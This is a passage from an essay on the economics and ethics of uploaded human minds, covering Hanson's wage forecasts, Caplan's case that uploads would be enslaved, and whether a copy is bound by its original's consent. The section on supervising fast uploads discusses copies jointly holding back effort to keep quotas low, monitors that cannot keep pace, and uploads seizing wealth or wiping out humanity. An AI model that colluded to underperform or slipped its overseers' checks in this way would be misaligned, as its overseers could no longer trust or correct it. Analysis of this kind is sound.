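where a is the growth rate of general technology, n that of the human population and p the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson sets a at 1 per cent and n at 1.5 per cent, and has computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35 per cent. With α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, the economy grows by a familiar 4.3 per cent a year. When machines can do all human work, labour's 0.25 moves from the slowly growing human population to fast-improving computers, so α becomes 0 and γ becomes 0.27. Growth jumps to 45 per cent a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

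Human wages don't fall if customers keep insisting on humans for some services. If 0.05 of labour's 0.25 stays with humans, output doubles every 27 months instead, and human wages rise with it. Rich people might, for example, pay for human waiters or musicians as a mark of status. But these jobs would depend entirely on customers' tastes, and nobody knows how many people they would employ.

Economists now apply similar reasoning to artificial intelligence. Pascual Restrepo's 2025 paper "We Won't Be Missed" models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. In this model, a person's wage approaches, in the long run, the value of the computing power needed to reproduce their work, and labour's share of total income approaches zero.

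### The forecasts of The Age of Em

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, uses standard economics to describe a society of uploads. Once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, he expects nearly all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In *Book review*, Bayesian Investor asks whether he means 50 per cent or 1 per cent above subsistence, and a commenter who appears to be Hanson guesses that 10 per cent would be typical.

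Hanson also expects most wages to go to copies of only about 1,000 originals, because an employer who can copy the best lawyer has little reason to hire the tenth best. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he put the number at about 300, and neither figure comes from data. Exceptional ability would also stop earning extra pay, because copying would make it as plentiful as ordinary ability. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes for Econlib, Hanson adds that firms would then hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, since lawyers would no longer cost more.

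Hanson expects the typical upload to run at 1,000 times human speed, so it would experience about 83 years in a month. He thinks a mind would become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience, and that workers would want to finish a career before the economy changed around them. Running faster would not change the pay for a given task, because a copy that runs twice as fast does twice the work and costs about twice as much.

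His boldest forecast is that the economy would double every month or so. He bases it partly on the time today's factories would need to produce their own mass in machines, which he puts at one to three months, and partly on history. The economy doubled about 250 times faster under farming than under foraging, and about 60 times faster again under industry. In IEEE Spectrum he infers that the next doubling time would be between a week and a month, although dividing the present 15 years by 60 gives about three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. Two past transitions are also very little evidence for a third. Caplan, in a longer critique for Econlib (2016), expects zoning, natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks to prevent anything like monthly doubling. The wage argument does not depend on this forecast. In the bookkeeper's case, pay collapses because computing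 gets cheaper, however fast the economy grows.

Hanson also assumed that other forms of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrived, but AI has advanced far faster than he expected. If an AI system can do a job for less than it costs to run an upload, the system's cost sets the wage for that job, and uploads lose the work along with humans.

### Owners and wage earners

Suppose two bookkeepers, Ana and Ben, stop earning enough to live on in the fourth year of the example. Ana starts with $20,000 in a fund that owns part of every company, and Ben has no savings. If Ana's fund grows as fast as the economy does in Hanson's growth model, it doubles every 18 months. By the time her wages fall short, it is worth about $100,000 and gains more each year than she needs to live on. If she left it untouched for nine years, it would reach $1.28 million. By then the job pays about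 $2,200 a year, which is too little for Ben to live on.

Ana gains because an economy can be rich even when wages are low. A thousand humans on $50,000 each earn $50 million between them, while a million copies on $2,000 each earn $2 billion. The copies spend most of that on hardware, electricity and cooling, so the money soon reaches the people who own computers, power stations and land. Hanson expects wages, which the copies would earn, to make up a larger share of world income than they do now.

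In 1994 Hanson argued that almost everyone could be better off if uploads were allowed, provided people owned a broad mix of assets. Many people own little besides their ability to work, so he suggested that workers could sell fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. They would have to sell early, because investors who expected wages to fall would pay very little for a bookkeeper's future wages. He also preferred taxing uploads to banning them, and would give the proceeds to those who lose out. He told io9 that without such help, humans who own nothing would depend on charity, and that charity from uploads might be a chance to become one.

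Wealth would probably become more unequal among uploads too, although their wages would be more equal. A fortune now tends to break up when its owner dies, but an upload could keep adding to one indefinitely. In the 2012 talk, Hanson roughly projected that the richest individual would own 3 per cent of the world's wealth, compared with about 0.02 per cent at the time.

### What happens when an assumption fails

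These results depend on different combinations of four assumptions: copying is free, sellers of labour compete, property is secure and nothing limits the number of copies.

If copying carries a charge, wages don't fall as far. A licence fee of $20,000 a year for each running copy would raise the lowest wage in the example from $2,000 to $22,000, and the human bookkeeper could earn that much too. A high price for the first scan would matter far less, because it could be spread across a million copies.

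Without competition, the gains go to whoever controls the copies. If one firm held the only file of a trained bookkeeper, it could charge clients $49,000, just under the human's price, and keep $47,000. Hanson thought groups of copies might limit their numbers to keep prices up. He also expected some uploads to let anyone run them for the cost of the hardware. Even a few of these could break a monopoly, since a client would pay extra for another upload only if it did the job better.

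A legal limit on numbers has a similar effect. If the law allowed 10,000 uploaded bookkeepers and the economy needed a million, humans would still do most of the work and set the price. Each upload would earn close to $50,000, and either the upload or the holder of its permit would keep the difference. Hanson doubts that such limits, or minimum wages, would last, because firms could run hidden copies or move to a country without these rules. His objection is weaker while uploads need large data centres, which are hard to hide, but it grows stronger as the hardware shrinks.

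Scarce resources could also limit the number of copies. The economists Aghion and Jones argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. If electricity or land were the bottleneck, more copies would bid up its price. Running costs would then stop falling, growth would slow, and landowners would take much of the gain. Humans would also face higher prices for land and power, so a wage that covers an upload's subsistence could still be too little for a human to live on.

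If property were insecure, wages would fall just as far, but owners could be ruined. Hanson hopes that humans would be treated like today's retirees, whom nobody robs, partly because robbing them would threaten the laws that protect everyone else. Caplan replies that fast uploads would have many more chances to change their minds. He supposes a 0.5 per cent chance that any one generation of uploads seizes human wealth, and arrives at about 40 per cent for each calendar year. That figure requires roughly 100 generations a year, but at 1,000 times human speed a year contains about 40 generations of 25 years each, which gives 18 per cent. Few people would accept even that risk to their savings every year. Caplan himself thinks employers would choose docile uploads, who would pose no serious threat.

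### Whether a subsistence life would be a good one

Hanson does not regard his forecast as a dystopia. He argues that an upload on a subsistence wage need not suffer the hunger, cold, illness and pain that a poor human may, and that a beautiful virtual home would cost little compared with the computing that runs its mind. Nearly everyone the upload knew would be equally poor, so poverty would carry less shame. Hanson adds that most humans before the industrial era, and nearly all animals, have lived at subsistence. Caplan observes that no parent would be comforted by this if their own child faced such a future.

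Uploads would spend most of their time working, perhaps 12 hours of each day they experienced. In *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reposted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom warns readers against judging this life by how miserable they would be in it, since the worker's own feelings are what matter. Employers would copy people who love their work.

This selection troubles the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, he accepts that the uploads might be happy but compares their world with *Brave New World*, whose citizens are also well fed and employed. If 99 per cent of people found a way of life horrifying, the economy could copy the other 1 per cent. Hanson's 1994 test has a similar problem. Under it, an upload agrees to a copy only if the copy's life would be worth living, but competition favours whoever sets that standard lowest. The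 agreement of the most copied uploads is therefore little evidence of whether most people would want such a life.

Alexander expects employers to go further and adjust workers' minds. They could suppress sexual desire, apply the equivalent of a stimulant to selected parts of the brain, and perhaps take control of the circuits that produce pleasure. Workers might then never want to think about anything except the current task. He imagines this as a step towards an economy in which automated companies trade only with one another. Such an economy could open mines, build factories and keep growing without benefiting anyone.

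In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that Alexander undervalues work. Alexander has a demanding job, writes long essays in his spare time and is the kind of person an upload economy would copy. Hanson also doubts that stripped-down minds would be the most productive, because workers who take breaks get more done, people notice hidden problems when their minds wander, and love and friendship help people cooperate.

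This is a good reason to expect early uploads to remain recognisably human, but copying lets an employer get the benefits of rest while giving workers very little of it. Alexander's example is a surgeon who, like the worker restarted every day from a Monday-morning file, gets one good night's sleep and never needs another. In a 2012 talk, Hanson describes a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day. Every morning his employer makes a thousand copies of him, each does a two-hour job, and all but one end. The remaining copy has the other 22 hours off. The copies spend about 2,000 hours working and 22 hours on everything else, so nearly 99 per cent of the plumber's experience is plumbing. If he enjoys plumbing, this may be a good life. But his memories of leisure are poor evidence that it is, since most of the copies never get any.

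### Selection against everything worthwhile

Hanson says he offers no assurances about the long term. Bostrom had already argued in his 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution" that competition among minds that can copy and change themselves might eliminate everything that makes life worth living. Suppose some uploads spend a tenth of their income on music, friendship and play, while others spend everything on making more copies. If neither group's habits make it more productive, the second group grows faster and eventually makes up almost the whole population, even if nobody wants this outcome or forces anyone into it.

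Bostrom argued that music and play may have been useful only in past conditions, so the fact that humans evolved to enjoy them does not show that they would still be useful. If people play music partly to show off intelligence and health, for example, they might stop once a direct inspection of their minds could prove those qualities. Non-stop drudgery might then be the most successful way of life.

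He also described a worse possibility, in which uploads save money by buying arithmetic, planning or language from specialist suppliers instead of running those parts of their own minds. If they replaced every function this way, the economy could be full of intelligent processes with no conscious being left to enjoy what they produced.

The argument shows what could happen under unrestrained competition but doesn't establish when. Hanson assumes that engineers will understand too little of the brain to rebuild it during the period he describes. He expects that period to last only a year or two by the calendar, which a typical upload would experience as one or two thousand years. People could also lose the competition without dying out. If property stayed secure, those who spent a tenth of their income on pleasure could become a tiny share of the population while their numbers and wealth still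 grew, much as Hanson expects of biological humans.

Bostrom thought the only reliable way to avoid the outcome was a singleton, his term for a single decision-making authority at the highest level that could restrain competition everywhere. Hanson agrees that strong global coordination could limit copying, but thinks it would require surveillance that is hard to manage.

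## Whether uploads would be enslaved

The wage forecast assumes that an upload can accept or refuse a job. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, thinks most uploads would have no such choice. The two economists debated this on their blogs in the summer of 2016, soon after *The Age of Em* came out. They argued mostly about incentives, particularly whether an owner who cared only about profit would earn more from slaves than from employees.

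### Caplan's five steps

Caplan does not claim that every upload would be a slave. He expects a large majority to be "effectively slaves with little human personality", and gets there in five steps:

1. Most people would not see uploads as human, so their legal systems would not either. Empathy evolved to help humans cooperate with one another, and people feel only a little of it for other animals.
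2. Humans would at first control whose brains to copy and the circumstances in which each copy woke up.
3. Without moral or legal barriers, the makers would follow their own interests, and slavery would be one of their options. The only selfish reason to reject it would be poor information about what workers can do.
4. Copying would supply that information. An employer could start a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel and record what they achieved. It could then threaten every later copy with horrible pain for doing less.
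5. Nothing would change this later. Kind treatment would cost more and more as the upload economy grew, and uploads bred for docility, like farm animals, would be unlikely to rebel.

In the fourth step, Caplan explains why he thinks uploads would fare worse than many slaves of the past. An owner who sets a high quota without knowing what his slaves can do will punish people who were doing their best. Caplan points out that if an owner threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output, he would have to kill nine slaves in ten. Owners therefore often added rewards, such as cash or better treatment. Uploads would mostly descend from a few exceptional people of known ability, so their owners could rely much more on threats.

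Caplan considers this outcome great because he doubts that uploads would be conscious. In his view, humans would be rich and safe, and uploads would feel "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder". But a faithful upload would respond to threats whether or not it felt anything, so his forecast could be right even if uploads are conscious, in which case the outcome would be a catastrophe.

### Four ways to divide control

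Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* starts from three property rights: control over a worker's pain, actions and income. A slave is someone whose three rights all belong to someone else. But an owner may profit from leaving the slave some control, and Hanson describes four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the worker controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | Very little, and the owner often inflicts pain | Rowing a galley, mining silver, picking cotton |
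| Mixed control | Many details of the work and some leftover income or status | Domestic slaves and slaves in complex jobs |
| Debt | Job, home and daily life, in return for fixed payments or a share of earnings | Many slaves in southern US cities |
| Ransom | All three rights, after the worker or associates buy them back | Slaves who borrowed to buy their freedom |

Full control suits work that a supervisor can easily see and count, such as picking cotton. But if an uploaded accountant notices a suspicious invoice and keeps quiet, her owner may never find out. To get her to speak up, the owner has to give her some stake in the result. Hanson thinks slavery then adds little, because a lender could collect much the same money from a free upload, who would be better motivated. If the law allowed slavery, he would expect full control in some jobs, but debt or ordinary employment in most.

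Hanson also doubts that owners would want the workers Caplan describes, who would never disagree with one another and would be upset only by disappointing their masters. Caplan (2016) argues that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them, and that slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this reason. Hanson answers in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility would matter that much only if uploads rebelled often and at great cost. He adds that extreme docility would make workers worse at taking the initiative or persuading others. Frequent, costly rebellions and extreme docility would each put slaves at a disadvantage against free workers. His objection is strong if the workers have no personality at all, but weaker if they are like an engineer who argues about designs all day and never questions being owned.

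Owners in the past had to capture, buy or raise every slave. Hanson concedes that if slavery were legal, one productive enslaved upload could supply enough copies to fill a whole slave sector, even if every other upload refused to work on those terms. The number of slaves would then depend on how many jobs slaves did more profitably than free workers.

### What an owner would gain

A slave's owner gains whatever the slave produces beyond the cost of keeping him. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, notes that there is no point in owning workers if labour is so abundant that they produce only their subsistence. Hanson's wage model predicts something close to this for uploads. Suppose an uploaded bookkeeper costs $2,000 a year to run, and free copies earn 10 per cent more, or $2,200. An owner could keep the extra $200 a year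 per copy, but would gain nothing if guarding and checking each copy cost that much. A reader at Overcoming Bias made the same point with a surplus of 0.1 per cent, which even very cheap monitoring would use up.

This protection disappears if something keeps upload wages high. In the earlier example, a firm with the only file of a trained bookkeeper could keep $47,000 a year from each copy. A legal limit on copying, such as one meant to protect human pay, would also make each permitted upload far more valuable to own, unless the law gave uploads a right to their earnings.

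Slavery could also pay at subsistence wages if fear made uploads work harder. Daron Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model this possibility. An employer chooses an amount of coercion, g, which could mean armed guards or confiscated identity papers, and at the same time offers a contract. A worker who refuses gets ū − g, where ū is the value of the worker's best alternative and g the harm the employer can do before the worker escapes. A worker who accepts chooses an effort a, which is also the probability that the job succeeds. The employer's best choice satisfies

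χ′(g) = a/η

Here χ(g) describes how the cost of coercion rises with its amount, g, and χ′(g) is its slope. η measures how expensive coercion is in general, which depends on technology and on whether slavery is legal. The employer pays a wage only when the job succeeds, and coercion lowers the wage it has to promise. The harder the worker tries, the more often the employer has to pay, and the more it saves through coercion. So in this model, more coercion goes with more effort. Employers use more coercion when workers have worse alternatives and when their output is worth more.

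Coercion also harms the worker more than it benefits the employer. If the job succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a threat that leaves the worker $10 worse off saves the employer $8 in wages on average, before the cost of making the threat. An employer may still use coercion, because the worker bears the loss. Hanson asks which arrangement would be most efficient, but an inefficient one can survive if it profits whoever chooses it. An upload that could run only on its owner's computer would have almost no alternative to working for that owner, so the model predicts heavy coercion. A right to move to another computer would reduce the coercion.

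Caplan's assumption of excellent information changes this result. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if an employer can dictate effort, workers work equally hard with or without coercion, and coercion only lowers their pay. Uploads paid near subsistence would have little pay to lose. In standard models with perfect monitoring, nobody has to carry out the threats either, so a workforce could live in fear without any visible punishment.

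### Skilled work and fear

Fenoaltea distinguishes work that needs effort from work that needs care, and argues that pain is a better incentive for the first. In the silver mines of colonial Potosí, for example, forced labourers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. Turpentine farms in the American South continued to rely on pain after slavery was formally abolished, and were the last employers outside the prisons to do so.

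Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer a different explanation for the pattern. In their model, workers who become more useful to their present employer face more coercion, so they avoid learning the skills that would make them useful. This explanation applies less well to uploads, because an owner could obtain a copy of someone who had trained for twenty years as a free person and had no reason to hold back while learning.

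Skilled slaves can also do more damage. Fenoaltea estimates that the property an American plantation slave could easily damage was worth about $200 per slave, a quarter of the average slave's price. An uploaded engineer with access to a company's code could destroy far more than the $2,000 it costs to run her for a year. Backups would limit the loss only if someone noticed the sabotage.

Caplan's main counterexample is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose leading scientists worked quickly on a very complex problem under the threat of death. He argues that research on motivating workers misses such cases because its subjects are free to quit. The example shows that people can do difficult thinking under terror. But the scientists also received high pay, good housing and state honours, and could work from stolen American designs, so how much the terror contributed is unclear. Hanson would probably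 call their situation mixed control.

### What the history shows

Hanson also argued that slaves had usually been a minority even where slavery was common, at about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen corrected him in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), writing that slaves made up at least 25 per cent of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57 per cent in South Carolina. A reply at Overcoming Bias, evidently from Hanson, said that the 10 per cent was for the whole United States. Even at that national share, slavery could support the economy of a whole region.

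The definition of slavery matters more than this percentage. Acemoglu and Wolitzky count serfdom and other forced labour along with slavery, and find that most labour transactions through much of history involved force or the threat of it. By that measure, the rarity of legal slavery is weak evidence that uploads would be free.

Another correction concerns Hanson's hope that debt would replace slavery. He had suggested that failures in credit markets might explain why American owners did not let slaves buy themselves on credit, though he thought it more plausible that full control was especially productive on plantations. Bradley Hansen replied that the South had well-developed credit markets, which financed the purchase of slaves. The reply at Overcoming Bias was that developed markets can still fail. But lenders had an obvious reason to prefer owners to slaves, who had no legal rights or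 property to pledge.

Owners also wanted things other than output. Hanson had called the sexual abuse of slaves overrated as an explanation, arguing that white men fathered only 1 or 2 per cent of slave babies. Bradley Hansen pointed out that nobody knows the true figure, and that up to 10 per cent of former slaves told Black interviewers that their father was white. Hanson later read a collection of planters' advice on managing slaves and partly changed his mind about where the harm lay. *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition* describes owners who made rules about sleep, clothes, cooking, marriage and worship, and usually enforced them with beatings. Most of these rules had little to do with output. Hanson thinks competition would reduce such control if it is wasteful, but would lead to "effective if not official slavery" if it is efficient.

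### Supervising a workforce that runs faster

The owners in Caplan's scenario must also be able to check on their workers. At a thousand times human speed, an upload would live through about two years and nine months in one human day. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, compared workers checked once a day to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. Recordings would not help much, because a human who watched one upload's recordings at normal speed, without ever sleeping, would see a thousandth of what it did.

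The owner could run the uploads at human speed, but a rival's uploads would then finish in an hour what his took six weeks to do. Test copies would help with uniform work, since an employer can compare a thousand copies reviewing similar contracts. They would help much less with designing a new product, because nobody knows how long that should take. The employer could give the same design job to three copies and compare the results, but would pay for three times the computing. Copies might also hold back together, because they expect a high score to raise the quota for everyone after them.

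Software could watch uploads as fast as they work. But an AI system that could tell whether an uploaded accountant had used good judgement might also be able to do the accounts, and then the owner would have less use for the upload.

That leaves uploads to supervise other uploads, and somebody has to motivate the supervisors. Southern planters had this problem with overseers, who changed jobs often and seldom had a stake in the farm's profits. Owners could see a good harvest more easily than the lasting harm done to the slaves who brought it in. McCluskey expects uploaded managers to treat uploaded workers with the empathy that human managers show their staff. Caplan thinks plantation owners selected overseers for their lack of sympathy, which suggests otherwise. An owner of uploads could copy such an overseer as easily as any other worker. Distant supervision would therefore make slavery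 less profitable but could also make it crueller, since a sadistic overseer would have almost three years with the workers before the owner next checked on them.

It also weakens Caplan's claim that nothing would change later. Owners who can't follow what their managers do can't be sure that those managers are still docile. McCluskey thinks uploads might start companies and become rich before humans could react. At a public debate in October 2016, Caplan (2016) understood Hanson to give a 30 per cent chance that uploads would exterminate humanity within a year. Hanson replied that he had meant at most 30 per cent, which is still a large risk for an owner to accept.

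### Which premises depend on law

Neither side has good evidence about how much sympathy people would feel for uploads. Caplan expects people to treat them worse than animals, more like characters in a video game. He cites *Twilight Zone* episodes in which attitudes change as soon as someone who looks human turns out to be a machine. One of his readers answered with a short story in which a human feels intense guilt for hurting a robot that shrieked. Seeing uploads as human would not be enough to free them, because slave owners knew that their slaves were human.

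Other empirical questions are what employers can learn from test copies, how well fear motivates skilled work and how closely owners can supervise. The answers probably differ from job to job.

Hanson points out in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either the people scanned would be volunteers who expected decent treatment, or someone would have to kill people against their will. He expects the volunteers to be successful people in a world that forbids slavery. But their expectations would not bind whoever later held the scans. A scan made under laws that protect uploads could be run without that protection in another country or after a change of government.

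Whether uploads can be enslaved depends on the law and its enforcement. A ban raises the cost of coercion, η, but only if inspectors can find hidden copies. Hanson's alternatives to slavery depend on law just as much. An upload can have a debt instead of an owner only if courts recognise its right to keep what is left after repayments. Otherwise, anyone who controls its computer can take everything. Hanson says that the harder it is for workers to change jobs, the more they resemble slaves. An upload whose file, computer and loan all belonged to one firm could be legally free but unable to work for anyone else.

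## Whether the original's consent covers the copies

An employer could answer the charge of slavery by pointing out that all its uploads come from volunteers. An accountant called Nora, for example, might sign a contract before her scan, and every copy of her would remember signing it. Whether her consent covers the copies depends on what she agreed to and whether the copies count as her.

### Three acts of consent

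Nora first agrees to be scanned. Present scanning methods destroy the brain, so this is like agreeing to an operation that her body will not survive. She decides as a living human, with time to consult a doctor and a lawyer.

Agreeing to be copied is a separate decision from agreeing to be scanned, and the running upload can decide again each time someone proposes another copy. Someone might accept a scan to escape a fatal illness and still refuse to let anyone run more than one copy of them. Hanson thinks uploads who could veto copies would feel more strongly that their existence was their own.

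Only the copy who will do the work can consent to it. She may remember a friendly conversation about the job, but now she faces a queue of tax returns, and the employer may switch her off if she refuses. A contract that treats the scanning form as consent to both the copying and the work gives the employer far more than Nora considered when she signed.

Nobody can consent to their own creation. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* proposes that an ethics committee should consent on behalf of a new "mindclone", a digital copy of a person, and that whoever consents for someone else must have that person's best interests in mind. Nora knows better than any committee what her copies would like, but she may not put their interests first. If the employer pays her a fee for each copy, she could retire on that income while the copies do nothing but work.

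### Whether a copy must keep the original's promises

Suppose Nora promised before the copying that her copy would work for the firm for ten years. If the copy is Nora, then the copy made this promise herself. Michael Cerullo's theory of branching identity implies that she did, because it holds that one stream of consciousness can split, so that Nora continues both in the upload that stays at home and in the one that goes to work. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* also allows one person to branch, by treating a person as a type that can have several instances, much as one novel has many printed copies.

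The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) describes a view on which there were two people all along, who shared one life until the copying, as two roads can share a stretch before they part. Both would then have made the promise. Oddly, the number of people who sign a contract would then depend on how many copies somebody makes later.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that identity matters less than people suppose. He imagined a surgeon dividing Parfit's brain and putting one half into the body of each of his two brothers. Both patients wake with his memories and character. They can't both be him, because they are two people, and there is no reason to think he is one rather than the other. Yet this is nothing like ordinary death, because almost everything he cared about in surviving continues in both. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival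 is psychological connection through memory, intention, belief and character.

Connection comes in degrees, so on Parfit's view the force of a promise does too. A copy that started an hour ago is about as closely connected to this morning's Nora as anyone is to themselves an hour earlier, so the promise binds her almost fully. Over time it would bind her less. Parfit could remember very little of his life twenty years before, and a copy running at a thousand times human speed would live through twenty years in about a week. The philosopher Bernard Williams saw a difficulty here, because promises do not come in degrees. A promise to accept erasure can't be partly carried out in the way that a court could reduce a copy's debt by a third.

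If the copy is instead a new person who began at the moment of copying, she remembers a promise somebody else made. One person's promise can't bind another, so she owes the firm nothing under it. Public opinion doesn't settle which view is right. UC Santa Barbara described a study by the psychologist John Protzko on whether obligations such as debts follow a mind that leaves its body, and the answer depended on who was asked.

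### A short-lived copy that changes its mind

In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson forecasts that most uploads will be copies that last only a few hours before they end or retire. He expects uploads to see this ending as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as death. Suppose Nora agrees at 8 a.m. to let the firm copy her for an audit and erase the copy at 6 p.m. At 3 p.m., the copy says she wants to go on living.

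The firm might reply that it made its agreement with the Nora of eight o'clock, so only she can cancel it. Parfit used similar reasoning in a story about a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates. The young man signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He does change it in middle age, and she refuses. Parfit approved of her reasoning that she made the promise to a younger self who no longer exists and so cannot release her from it.

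In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) objects that Parfit breaks his own rule. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away his inheritance, because nobody can make a promise that binds someone else.

The same objection defeats the firm's reply, so what Nora said at eight cannot justify erasing the afternoon copy. If the copy is still the person who agreed, she can withdraw her agreement, as a patient can on the way to the operating theatre. If she is someone else, Nora never had the power to agree to the copy's erasure.

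The copy may still owe the firm something for breaking her word. A boxer who agreed to twelve rounds can stop after three and lose his fee, but nobody may force him to keep fighting.

People sometimes ask others to ignore their later wishes. A man going into surgery may tell the staff to disregard anything he shouts as the anaesthetic wears off. This is reasonable because he will be confused when he shouts, and he can confirm the next day that they did the right thing. But the afternoon copy is thinking clearly, and if the firm erases her, she will never look back on her objection. The Nora who stayed at home may approve tomorrow, but she won't remember objecting.

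Nora's own memories would also mislead her. After five hundred of these agreements, she would remember agreeing each time and then carrying on with her day, because the erased copies' memories never reach her. If fifty of those copies had begged to continue, she wouldn't know unless someone told her. Her consent is informed only if she can see how earlier copies felt by the end.

### Asking until someone agrees

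Suppose a firm scans 1,000 people and offers each upload a job with hundred-hour weeks. Two accept and 998 refuse. The firm then makes five million copies of each of the two. All ten million of its workers consent, although 99.8 per cent of the uploads it asked said no.

A firm that hired humans could not do this. If one person in 500 accepted, it would have to ask five billion people before it filled ten million posts, so it would probably offer shorter hours instead. Refusals therefore help other workers too, because unfilled posts push employers to improve their terms. Copying removes this pressure, since copies of the two who accept can fill every post. Scanning more people makes the problem worse, because with a million uploads the firm could offer terms that only two in a million would accept.

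The two who accept may love the work, and being selected by the firm does not invalidate their consent. But their consent is poor evidence that the job is tolerable. Suppose all 1,000 people would cope equally badly with hundred-hour weeks and differ only in how well they can predict this. The two who accept will then be those who most overestimate how well they would cope. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the prize was worth.

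The firm could put the offer to a thousand copies of Nora, varying the wording and the time of day, and keep only a copy that said yes, so it might not need to find an unusually compliant person. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could experiment on exact copies to find psychological weaknesses and refine attacks that would then work on everyone copied from the same mind.

"Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society" tentatively proposes that if a digital mind can give informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. It adds that such consent does not reliably protect even a mind as capable as a human adult, because someone may have engineered the consent, or market demand for compliance may allow one unusually compliant individual to multiply into an enormous exploited underclass.

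Bostrom and Shulman also propose that makers should design and treat minds so that those able to judge their own creation are likely to approve of having been created. But the firm copied the people most inclined to say yes, so the hundred-hour workers might approve for the same reason they consented. Makers could also design minds to approve. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza worry about artificial minds made to sacrifice themselves cheerfully. Approval is also ambiguous, because a copy may be glad to exist and still find the hours outrageous.

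For this reason, Bostrom and Shulman add that makers should try not to produce minds that will probably be miserable, even if those minds would be glad to have been made. A firm can't meet this condition just by choosing compliant people to copy, but the condition requires someone other than the worker to judge whether the worker is miserable.

### A copy that would not otherwise exist

The firm could also say that it has harmed nobody, because the copy's life is still worth living and she would never have existed if the firm hadn't had a bad job to fill. Philosophers call the difficulty behind this defence the non-identity problem.

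The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* illustrates the problem with a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. For $50,000, a couple agree to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a rich man as a slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living. If the couple had refused, they would probably have conceived at a different moment, from a different egg and sperm, and had a different child. The contract therefore does not make this child worse off. If an act can be wrong only when it is bad for someone, it seems to follow that the couple did nothing wrong, which is very hard to believe.

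The argument that a copy owes her existence to the job applies only if she is a new person. If she is Nora, the firm has given a bad job to someone who already existed. An employer therefore can't use this argument while also holding the copy to Nora's promise, because that requires the copy to be Nora.

Even if the copy is a new person, the firm could have started the same file for a better job. A child's identity probably depends on which egg and sperm meet, but it is unclear what a copy's identity would depend on. If it depends on the file, the same copy could have had the better job, and the firm has harmed her in the ordinary sense.

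The defence also applies only to the decision to start the copy. Once she is running, the firm can shorten her hours without ending her existence, so long hours make her worse off than she could have been.

Some philosophers accept that creating a person in such a case wrongs nobody. David Heyd holds that comparing someone's existence with their non-existence makes no sense, so creating a person can't harm them, however terrible their life. David Boonin limits the conclusion to lives worth living. He thinks people condemn Kavka's couple because a bad life normally means someone has made the person living it worse off, and people easily forget that this case is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who have the difference clearly in mind still judge such choices wrong.

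Others think an act can be wrong without being bad for any particular person. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, so the firm should have used its computer to run a happier worker. But on this view, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can also be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Copying could make this a practical choice, and on the total view it might then be right to create a trillion workers with bad jobs. A narrower principle avoids this by requiring the firm to choose the happier worker only when it could run one in place of the other.

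A firm might also wrong a copy without making her worse off, by failing to give her something that a creator owes to anyone it creates. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* compares makers to parents, which supports this idea. Other philosophers focus on the creator's reasons and attitudes. On their view, Kavka's couple act wrongly because they have a child in order to sell it, even if the child is later glad to be alive. These two replies suit copies best because neither requires comparing the copy's life with no life at all.

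Courts have mostly accepted the kind of argument the firm makes. In "wrongful life" cases, children born with serious disorders sue medical staff who failed to warn their parents or to use the available tests properly. Most courts have rejected these claims because the child would not otherwise have existed. A copy who sued over her creation might lose for the same reason. But a law could set conditions for starting copies, and a court could punish a firm for breaking them without asking whether the copy was better off existing.

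### What a workable rule would cost

Under such a law, every copy could stop work at any time through a channel the employer does not control. If one copy in fifty stopped halfway through a job and a replacement started the job over, the firm would pay for about 1 per cent more computing.

The right to stop does the copy little good if the firm then erases her, so she would also need a right to continue in some form. Hanson expects that keeping retired uploads running slowly would be very cheap, because the cost of running an upload falls roughly in proportion to its speed. If an upload costs $2,000 a year at human speed, as in the earlier bookkeeping example, it would cost $2 a year at a thousandth of that speed. A retired copy would then experience one day while almost three years passed outside.

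But even this is expensive compared with a short job. Two hours of work at human speed would use about 46 cents of computing. If computing prices kept halving every two years, paying for the copy's retirement indefinitely would take about $7, fifteen times the cost of the job. Retiring every short-lived copy would cost far more than the firm saves by using them. If only one copy in fifty asked to retire, the cost would average 14 cents a job, and if one in a thousand asked, less than a cent.

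Storing a copy without running her might cost less, especially if the operator recorded only her differences from her starting file. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving early artificial minds that face restrictions for public safety, so that society can compensate them later. A law could require the same for copies who object to erasure.

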